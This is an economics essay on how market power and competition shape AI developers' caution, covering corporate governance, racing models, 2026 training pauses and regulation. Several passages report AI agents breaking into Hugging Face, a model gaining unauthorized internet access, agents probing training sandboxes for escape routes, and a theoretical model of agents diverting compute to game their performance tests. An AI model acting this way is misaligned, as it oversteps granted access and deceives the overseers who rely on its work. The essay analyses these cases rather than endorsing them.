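If the trustees thought Anthropic had become careless, they could replace their four directors, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive. But according to thezvi, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them remain, and regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders' views will therefore probably matter most in a dispute over a costly trait. Public shareholders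 can't outvote them, and nobody can buy the company without their consent, so Alchian and Kessel's argument that a more profit-minded buyer will take over a wasteful monopoly doesn't apply.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer would find it hard to replace the board quickly.

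A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. In the October 2025 restructuring, it received about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, these rules protect caution more strongly than the general duty to balance interests. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation could provide little outside check on the company.

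OpenAI's history also suggests that a board can have the formal power to make a decision but be unable to keep the company together afterwards. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

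Founders who can't be removed may not use their freedom to be cautious either. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) studied what managers did after 30 American states passed laws between 1985 and 1991 that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. The paper could therefore compare factories in the same place and year whose owners were under different laws, which helped separate the effect of the laws from that of the local economy.

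Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories but opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. In an earlier study of whole firms, the same two economists had found that wages rose by 1% to 2%, or about $500 a year for each worker. The managers seem to have preferred to avoid difficult decisions, whereas Jensen would have expected them to expand their companies. The laws may have mattered less than the economists assumed, since many boards could already fight off a hostile bidder by issuing cheap shares to everyone else. Giroud and Mueller later found that costs rose only in uncompetitive industries, which suggests that rivals can discipline managers when shareholders can't.

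Anthropic's founders are safer in their jobs than most of those managers were, but having to pay for $105 billion of computing a year leaves them little room for a quiet life. They also say they founded the company for a public purpose, which few managers of American factories would have said of their own firms. So far, the clearest item in the accounts that serves an aim other than profit is the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The charge was about five times what Anthropic would have lost that quarter from the 2% refusal policy, although it reduced shareholders' value rather than cash.

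## Delaying or withholding a model while rivals race

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and then cancelled an update to its flagship model shortly before the planned release. A delay mainly uses up time, whereas refusals and warnings reduce sales for as long as a developer keeps them. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend two of those months on extra testing and still release first, even if it earns very little on each customer. Its lead gives it room to delay regardless of its markup, and a developer with a large markup may have no lead.

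Waiting still costs a leading developer money. In the example of four equal developers, each has fixed costs of $0.50 a month per potential customer. Now one of them has finished a model worth $3 a month more to each customer than anything on sale. The table gives that developer's monthly gross profit per potential customer if its rivals don't change their prices.

| μ | It releases first | Nobody has released such a model | All three rivals have released one and it hasn't |
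|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.25 | $1.33 | $0.73 |
| $2 | $1.74 | $0.67 | $0.19 |

When μ is 2, a developer that holds its model back while ahead of its rivals gives up more than $1 a month per potential customer but still covers its fixed costs. If rivals have already released similar models, holding back costs the developer only 48 cents a month per potential customer, but its gross profit falls well below its fixed costs.

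Even the developer that has fallen behind can briefly delay a model. In a market of 100 million people, its shortfall is about $31 million a month, so investors could cover a two-month delay with about $62 million. A trait that cost $31 million every month would eventually put it out of business.

A developer that holds back a finished model can keep training the next one, but one that stops training may delay all its later models too. A markup brings in money every month, whereas a lead used up by delay is gone unless the developer improves faster than its rivals. Followers now seem able to catch up within months.

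### Speed, safety and the number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first firm to succeed wins an enormous prize, but a mistake could harm everyone. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

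They also find a critical market size. In a smaller market, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a larger one, they race even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe would cost every firm 100, and AGI has a 10% chance of causing one. The winner can expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it, the firm can expect −10. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a firm that had dropped out as much as one that had kept racing, so the firm may as well try to win.

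Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers spend some of them on safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. This matters for any argument that rents pay for caution, since in a crowded industry they could pay for a faster race instead.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a nearly opposite result about the number of rivals. In this model, each developer chooses x, the amount of freedom it allows its technology. A higher x makes the technology more powerful, but there is an unknown level beyond which it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Developer i's expected payoff is

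[1 − F(x_max)]·π_i·x_i^α / Σ_j x_j^α − F(x_max)

where x_max is the highest x that anyone chooses, F(x_max) is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and π_i is the value of winning compared with a loss of 1 from the catastrophe. The larger α is, the more a small advantage in power helps a developer win.

Only the least careful developer affects the risk. A more careful developer can therefore lower its caution to the same level without adding risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of caution, and the one most eager to win determines that level.

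For N identical developers, Polborn's condition for nobody to want to loosen further simplifies to

α·(N − 1)·π / (N·(N + π)) ≤ ε(x)

The left side measures the incentive to loosen. On the right, ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when x rises by 1%.

Suppose α is 1 and the benefit of winning is half the harm of a catastrophe. There is no risk up to an x of 1, and each unit beyond that adds about a 2% risk of catastrophe. Two developers will go to an x of at least 5, where the chance of a catastrophe is 7.7%. Four developers can stop at about 4.2, where it is 6.1%. A single developer has nobody to beat and stays at 1. The risk is highest with two developers because loosening a little is less likely to change who wins when there are more of them.

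But in the formula, a third developer reduces the temptation only if π is below 1, meaning that the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is ten times the loss, the left side rises from 0.42 with two developers to 0.54 with four. Polborn allows the catastrophe to be something milder than extinction. If it were a scandal that drove some customers away from the whole industry, the gain from winning could easily exceed the loss, and additional rivals would make developers more reckless.

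The two papers also differ on whether safety uses up resources. In Polborn's 2025 model, restraint uses none directly, while in the later one safety takes resources that could have gone into speed. A stricter refusal policy is closer to the earlier model, and months of testing on expensive computers are closer to the later one. More rivals could therefore lead developers to cut back on testing without making their assistants any less strict.

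Waiting usually has some value when the outcome is uncertain, because a firm can learn more before it commits. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from this standard result in investment theory and asks why the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan answers that each is trying to reach AGI first.

### Launching too early, or waiting for a rival

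*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to launch an AI system now or in a second period. A system may turn out to be unsafe, in which case it harms society and the firm pays for part of the harm. Launching reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the test may be wrong. A firm that launches first gets a larger share of the later market.

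A simplified version with invented figures shows how competition can rush both firms. There is an 80% chance that both systems are safe and a 20% chance that both are unsafe. A firm that launches now earns 50 in the first period if its system is safe and pays 250 in damages if it isn't, so it can expect

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 250 = −10

Testing would reliably show which is true before the second period, when a safe market is worth 100. If both firms wait, each has an 80% chance of getting half of that market, an expected value of 40.

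Suppose the firm that launches first gets 80 of the 100 and its rival gets 20. The first firm expects −10 + 0.8 × 80 = 54, while the rival expects 16. If both launch now, each expects −10 + 0.8 × 50 = 30. Launching now is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both launch, and each expects 30 instead of the 40 it would expect if both waited. If going first brought only 60 of the 100, launching alone would be worth 38, and both would wait.

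Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose that testing reveals nothing and going first brings no advantage. If neither of two firms launches, nobody learns whether the systems are safe, and neither firm earns anything. A firm that launches alone expects to earn 30, while the one that watches expects 40, so each would rather the other went first.

Choi and colleagues find that a premature launch becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the two systems become more alike. If one system is safe, a similar one probably is too, so a firm can expect a serious rival in the second period and has more to gain by launching first. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms switch from launching too early to waiting for each other. When the risk is high enough, neither launches in the first period, and competition makes no difference.

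Some firms may also launch because they expect their rival to, even though both would have waited if each had trusted the other to do the same. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Even a monopolist with plenty of time may launch at the wrong moment for society. In their model, its incentives are right only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals its customers' gains divided by its profit. If an accident would cost society $10 billion and the developer would pay $2 billion of that, customers would have to gain four times as much as the developer earns. If they gained less, it would launch too readily.

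The assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system doesn't hold for open-weight models, since people will already have copies. Developers that keep their weights closed can also learn from a limited launch. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI paused one model's internal use when problems emerged, improved the safeguards, and restored limited access. OpenAI wrote that tests before deployment are essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss." In such a case a developer can learn from deployment without waiting for a rival to take the risk or exposing the public to it.

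### A lead large enough for both

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when developers pay different prices for computing power. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s are

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing spent on each, and A and B measure how productive that spending is. The chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and in a disaster everybody loses.

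If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all its computing multiplies safety by about 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and by about 1.19 when θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing for everyone therefore makes disaster more likely when θ is large, because the added capabilities reduce safety more than the added safety spending raises it.

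The result is different when only one developer gets cheap computing. If the discount is large enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can shift its attention from performance to safety, and the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. But a small discount can reduce safety, because the developer spends some of the savings on racing harder while its rivals are still a threat.

A lead in time may work in the same way. A developer two years ahead could spend a year on safety, while one two weeks ahead might put everything into staying ahead. If so, a modest increase in market power could make a developer less cautious, while a larger increase could make it more cautious. This is an analogy, since developers in the model choose their spending once rather than over time. In the model, developers also can't enter or leave the race, and Jensen and colleagues computed its results for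 particular cases, mostly with two developers.

They also tested whether helping the more careful developer, meaning the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, makes everyone safer. Helping usually worked when that developer was much more worried than its rivals. When it was only somewhat more worried, cheap computing often made a disaster more likely. An investor who backs a slightly more cautious laboratory to improve safety might therefore reduce it.

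### What developers gave up in 2026

None of these models predicts how much a pause of a few weeks would cost a company still selling its older products. In 2026 several developers paused or delayed work, and one turned down a customer's terms.

OpenAI's pauses are the best documented. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by August the company thought its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. In response, it put a major training run on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September a configuration error gave another model limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It also scrapped the release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra,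 and unveiled a new Astra model in its place (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

| Decision | What the developer gave up | How long | Sales or position afterwards | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows training, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Existing products stayed on sale; effect on revenue unknown | The Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra's hacking ability |
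| OpenAI stops training again, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Effect on revenue unknown | New safeguards, and releases of cheaper models |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | An October update to its flagship | Until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 | Rivals overtook the older Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra |
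| Anthropic pauses training environments, summer | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Third-quarter revenue up by nearly half on the second | A shortage of computing and stronger competition from OpenAI |
| Meta delays a Muse model | An earlier release | Unclear | Little direct revenue to lose | Advertising paid for the models |
| Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department | Military business on the department's terms | Still a listed business risk in October | Total revenue kept growing | Fast growth in demand from businesses |

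OpenAI's new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research," according to Help Net Security, and many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI prioritized moving safety research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the monitored models' computing use. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who thought the company had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. With annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $15 million in less than three hours, so the lost time probably mattered more than the cost of the investigation.

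The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI's models were still gaining eight points a month on LMArena, as they did in 2023 and 2024, a 25-day delay would leave the next model about seven points lower on any given date. The imaginary assistant that refused 2% of prompts lost about six points. Both handicaps are small by this rough measure. The estimate for the pauses may be too high, because work on customer products continued, or too low, because the largest run started later and some projects stayed on hold.

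GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a commercial product. Its replacement came out about two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the withheld model. In the meantime, customers could buy the first GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also lists GPT-6.1 Sol, released on September 29, and GPT-6.1 Terra, released on October 26. It described Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price per token.

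OpenAI's rivals moved ahead during that time. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, it scored 62 on a broad index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The old Astra was at about 57, so OpenAI had been about eight points behind the leader and was still three behind after the release.

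OpenAI also charged 20% less per token for the new Astra, and its average cost on the index's tasks fell from $6.24 to $4.00. OpenAI says the new model beat Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI may have lowered prices in response to Google, whose Carbon had undercut the old Astra at launch, or because the new model was more efficient. Either way, the lower prices make it harder to tell from later sales how much the delay cost OpenAI.

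OpenAI may also have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to disappoint customers. It told Bloomberg that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization and explaining what it had done. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants both. If so, withholding the model would have protected OpenAI's reputation as well as the public, and it isn't clear that the company expected to lose money by it.

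Meta had less to lose from a delay, because advertising pays for its models. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay didn't mean Meta was slowing down in general. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted the two companies a month earlier.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about how the department could use Claude, not when. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. The label could cost Anthropic more if it discouraged military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic's October filing still listed the Pentagon among its business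 risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Growth during a pause

Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter in which it paused its riskier training environments. We can't tell from this whether the pause cost the company anything without knowing how much revenue would have grown otherwise.

Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month and its revenue normally grows by 10% a month. After five months it will be earning $8.05 billion a month. If it loses one month's growth to a pause, it will be earning $7.32 billion instead. That is 46% more than it earned at the start, but over $700 million a month less than it would have earned without the pause.

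Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so it must have been about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore grew by roughly 145% in the second quarter, about three times as fast as in the third.

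This doesn't show that the pause was expensive either. Thezvi attributes the weak quarter to other problems: people disliked several of Anthropic's models, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data put some people off, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some observers also blamed the season, and any company growing this fast would probably slow down eventually.

A training pause should affect sales mostly after the quarter in which it happens, because customers in that quarter are buying models the developer has already trained. If the pause delays the next model by three weeks, sales will suffer when that model would have come out. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November, so any delay had not kept Anthropic out of first place, although the company might have had a better model by then without the pause.

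A pause can even increase revenue for a while. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter, and chips that aren't training a model may be able to serve customers. In that case, revenue would look best while the developer was falling behind on its next model.

Investors' reactions are no better a measure of the pauses' effect. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That suggests the pauses had not ruined its prospects, but investors were valuing many years of future profit and weighing plenty of other news.

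### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' written policies indicate how large a lead they think they need before slowing down. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models. Two of these frameworks refer directly to competitors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, makes a pause depend on Anthropic having a "significant lead" over its competitors. This fits the result in Jensen and colleagues that a developer far enough ahead can be both first and safe. But the promise no longer applies when rivals are close, which is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. It's unclear whether a three-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index would count as significant,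 and Anthropic's managers would have a strong interest in the answer.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own safety requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

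This last condition prevents two developers with the same rule from lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to remain stricter than the other. A third developer without the rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own. In Polborn's model, too, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. The clause's reasoning resembles the excuse that Dewatripont and Tirole examined, "if I don't do it, someone else will," although OpenAI has to show that someone else already has.

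Both clauses also make the promise a weaker signal to rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a developer that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A developer that will speed up again as soon as a competitor gets close has made a much weaker commitment. OpenAI's rivals kept releasing better models while its flagship update was on hold, but this is poor evidence against the theory because OpenAI had promised only a temporary pause and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling."

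Anthropic may find it increasingly hard to wait. Thezvi interprets its stock market filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow the pace of development only if the rest of the industry did too. In the filing, it also warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If models start to improve themselves quickly, a one-month delay could set a developer back much further than it does now. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors that new models might then arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

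In 2026, developers were in some ways more cautious than these clauses suggest. OpenAI paused twice while Anthropic and Google were close behind or ahead. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used the second pause to cut its training systems off from the internet and have AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming. Separately, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs as of October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

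But OpenAI paused after its own models had broken into another company or reached the internet without permission. Carrying on could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and worried customers, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how long it would hold back a profitable model because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

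## The dangers of market power, and common rules as an alternative

Market power that lets a developer keep an unpopular safeguard will also let it keep an unpopular bias. In the four-developer market with μ at $4, one developer could carry a handicap of up to $4.76 a month, whether its assistant declines to write malware or steers users toward its owner's politics.

Even a monopolist with no agenda can choose badly. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that prices don't convey how much quality is worth to customers who would still buy if the product got slightly worse. A monopolist therefore sets quality to suit the customers who are close to leaving. Let P(q, a) be the highest price at which it can sell to q customers when quality is a, and let c(a) be the cost of serving each one. For a given number of customers, the monopolist improves quality until

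P_a(q, a) = c′(a)

where P_a is what a little more quality is worth to the last customer. The customers and the firm together would do best if the average customer's valuation equaled c′(a) instead. As Amir, Gama and Maret (2019) explain in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, quality can end up too low or too high, depending on which of the two valuations is larger.

Suppose a monopolist has 10 million subscribers. Eight million rely on its assistant and would pay $3 a month more if it admitted uncertainty more often. The other two million are casual users who are close to cancelling, and the same change would make the product worth $1 a month less to each of them. To keep everyone, the developer would have to cut the price by $1, which would cost it $10 million a month. It therefore leaves the assistant as it is, even though the change would be worth a net $22 million a month to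 its customers as a group. If the casual users liked flattery and the others disliked it, the developer could add flattery and raise its price.

Amir and colleagues show that when the price is fixed, as it is for a free chatbot, a monopolist always provides less of the quality that customers value than would be best for them and the firm together. This is because it earns something from each new customer an improvement attracts but nothing from the benefit to existing ones. They also give an example in which a monopolist charges less than a social planner would and sells a worse product, so a low price doesn't prove that customers are well served.

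Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (2010) extends Spence's argument to businesses that serve several groups at once. For example, the developer of a chatbot that carries advertising serves both users and advertisers, and will consider how much the ads annoy users who might leave, but not those who will stay anyway. In a comment with the same title, Tan and Wright (2018) point out that Weyl misstated the key formulas comparing private and socially optimal prices. Weyl's results explain a platform's incentive to adjust a price slightly, but the total distortion can be very different.

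### Competition among biased suppliers

A monopolist can neglect its regular users because they have nowhere better to go. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user who can choose among several AI models, each built to serve its maker's interests, can do as well as she would with one built to serve hers. They find that she can if her goals are close to a weighted mix of the makers' goals:

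|Σ_i w_i·U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's gain from taking action a when the facts are y, U_i is maker i's gain, the weights w_i are zero or positive, and c is any constant. The condition must hold to within a small error ε for every action and every set of facts.

Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. In the table, which uses invented figures, each company values the patient's health as the doctor does but also gains 6 if she prescribes its own drug.

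| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Value to A's maker | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Value to B's maker | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Value to C's maker | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Average of the three makers | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The average is the doctor's own valuation plus 2, so the condition holds exactly, even though two of the three makers would rather she prescribed an inferior drug. If their models have led her to prescribe B and she switches to A, B's maker would lose 4, A's maker would gain 8 and C's maker would gain 2. A's maker and C's maker therefore each have a reason to release a model that shows her why A is better. The same reasoning applies whenever the condition holds, because anything that makes the user better off also benefits at least one maker.

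If A's maker left the market, no weighting of the other two would rank drug A first, and the doctor would lose this protection. A merger or bankruptcy among AI developers could have the same effect, so market power is worrying even when the surviving developers mean well.

Having many suppliers doesn't help if they all share a bias. If every drug maker gained whenever the doctor prescribed a drug instead of rest, averaging their interests would not remove the bias toward drugs. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that most AI developers may similarly gain from flattering their users.

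To see how easily the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded its instructions up to 100 times to produce slightly different judges. The best weighted mix of these judges came much closer to the original than any single one. They found the same pattern with film ratings and answers to opinion polls. Because a mix can put all its weight on one model, the best mix can never do worse than the best single model, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

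The user also has to know how well each model serves her. In one version of the theory, she tries them all, works out which gives her the best results on average, and then uses only that one. She can't make this comparison if she can't tell when a confident answer is wrong.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. When developers can tailor their models to each user, competition again serves everyone about as well as an aligned model that knows only what all the developers know. This holds if each developer's interest in one user's choices is separate from its interest in another's, and if each user's goals are roughly a mix of the developers' interests in her. These conditions aren't enough when each developer must offer one model to everybody, as with open weights. A developer may then withhold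 information from everyone because it dislikes what some people would do with it, and in one equilibrium users learn almost nothing useful from the models.

Withholding information counts as a failure in this theory because every user loses. But a developer does much the same thing when it refuses detailed questions about pathogens to protect people who aren't using the model. In both papers, an aligned model is one that serves its user. For someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers, that means a model that helps him do it, and competition may supply one if even a single developer wants his business. If every developer objects to helping him, his goals are no longer a mix of theirs, and the theory doesn't guarantee that he will get such a model.

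Collina and colleagues compare their result with an older finding by Jacques Thisse and Xavier Vives that firms compete prices down to marginal cost when they can set a separate price for each customer. Customers benefit, but a developer selling at marginal cost could not pay for training, let alone for caution.

### When market prices restrain AI agents

AI agents may also act against the interests of the firm that uses them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers agents that divert some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorized task. For example, an agent that pursues both the firm's profit and a high score on its performance tests might work on passing those tests instead of writing the software its owner wanted.

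Market prices give the agent a reason to limit how much capacity it diverts. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful computing and hire fewer workers at the going wage. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful computing more profitable. In Pinter's illustration, output is proportional to a^0.2, where a is the share of capacity in useful work, so the last unit of that capacity adds an amount proportional to a^(−0.8). Halving a makes that last unit worth 74% more.

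However, diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits all firms at once. In the same illustration, the disaster destroys 99% of output, and its chance is 1 − e^(−5X) if agents divert a share X of capacity. When they divert half, the chance is 92%. Compared with no diversion, the last unit of useful work is then worth 74% more if the disaster doesn't happen, but its expected value is 84% lower. Pinter assumes that the disaster doesn't reduce the agent's test score, so working on the test becomes relatively more attractive.

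The same economy can therefore settle into very different outcomes. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of disaster is about 14%. In another, they divert 87% and disaster is almost certain. An unstable equilibrium lies between the two. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced the agents' test scores as much as it reduced profits.

Pinter chose these figures to show that several outcomes are possible, not to predict one. When he asked leading AI models for plausible figures, their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence because AI models are the kind of system whose behavior is in question.

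Each firm treats the shared risk as beyond its control, so it has little reason to reduce that risk and may install too much AI capacity. But in one version of the model with two industries, adding capacity in one industry raises prices in the other enough to reduce total diversion. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in the other.

Putting many firms' agents under a common controller doesn't reliably help either. The controller would consider both the shared risk and the fact that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, so Pinter finds that total diversion could go up or down. Firms can do better by jointly moving some spending from AI capacity to checking what their agents do, but a firm acting alone would bear the cost while sharing the reduction in risk with everyone else.

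### A handicap that every supplier carries

A common rule can protect third parties without relying on any developer's market power. In the logit market, a trait that every supplier must adopt lowers the value of every product by the same φ, and developer i's share becomes

s_i = e^(−φ/μ)·exp((v_i − p_i)/μ) / [e^(−φ/μ)·Σ_j exp((v_j − p_j)/μ)]

The factor e^(−φ/μ) cancels, so shares and profits don't change, however large φ is and however similar the products are. The same happens in Dewatripont and Tirole's demand system for suppliers with different ethics, where every customer buys from one of the suppliers and responds only to differences in net price.

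Customers bear the whole loss instead. With a handicap of $2 a month and 100 million customers, they lose $200 million of value a month and the developers lose nothing. Developers therefore have little reason to resist a rule that is more burdensome than necessary. To weigh the customers' loss against the harm the rule prevents, a regulator has to know how much value the average customer loses because of the trait. Spence thought prices fail to provide this kind of information.

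The cancellation fails if customers can turn to a supplier that doesn't follow the rule, such as a foreign company or a firm hosting an open-weight model. If the exempt supplier starts with a share s₀ and nobody changes prices, its share after the rule takes effect is

s₀ / [s₀ + (1 − s₀)·e^(−φ/μ)]

The table gives this share for a handicap of $2 a month.

| μ | Exempt supplier starts with 5% | Exempt supplier starts with 20% |
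|---|---|---|
| $4 | 8% | 29% |
| $2 | 13% | 40% |
| $1 | 28% | 65% |

An exempt supplier that few people use draws few customers away from the developers bound by the rule at first, but that number grows quickly as products become more alike. Even so, the rule spreads the trait much further than one developer could. Among five equal developers with μ at $2, a developer that adopted the trait alone and kept its price unchanged would have 8% of customers. If four of the five had to adopt it, each would have 15%, and the trait would cover about 60% of use.

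The four might not survive, though. Before the rule, each one's gross profit only just covered its fixed costs of 50 cents a month per potential customer. Under the rule, that gross profit would fall to about 37 cents. With μ at $4, it would fall from $1.00 to about $0.89, which would still cover fixed costs.

These shares cover all use, but the people who cause the most harm may be the quickest to leave. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack might value a strict assistant at $20 a month less. With μ at $4 and an exempt supplier that starts with 5% of the market, 89% of such people would end up with that supplier, compared with 8% of customers who value the strict assistant at only $2 a month less. A rule against helping with cyberattacks could therefore cover more than 90% of ordinary use and still miss most deliberate attackers. This would be less of a problem for a rule against flattery,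 because much of the harm falls on ordinary users who may not bother to switch.

Some customers may stop using AI instead of switching. The same formula applies, with s₀ as the share of people who already go without AI, but customers who stop get no help with malware from a less careful supplier. Fewer customers may move to open-weight models than the table suggests, since Lisk found that customers on OpenRouter rarely moved between proprietary and open-source products when prices changed. But those customers were responding to small price changes, not to a refusal.

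### Laws, pledges and agreements

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a law that raises safety standards for many developers at once. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report on them.

Such a law burdens small developers more, because testing and reporting cost them more per customer. A rule meant to replace market power could therefore increase it by driving small developers out. Exempting them would avoid this but leave another gap in the law's coverage. A requirement to refuse certain requests burdens developers more evenly, because its cost depends mostly on how many customers mind the refusals.

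A law also has to make breaking the rule unprofitable. In the four-developer market, a developer that drops a shared $2 trait raises its monthly gross profit per potential customer by 58 cents when μ is $4. When μ is $2 and the market is more competitive, the gain is 64 cents, which nearly doubles gross profit from $0.67 to $1.31. In a market of 100 million potential customers, either gain comes to roughly $60 million a month. A regulator that caught half of all violations would have to fine the developer about $120 million for each month of cheating to cancel the expected gain.

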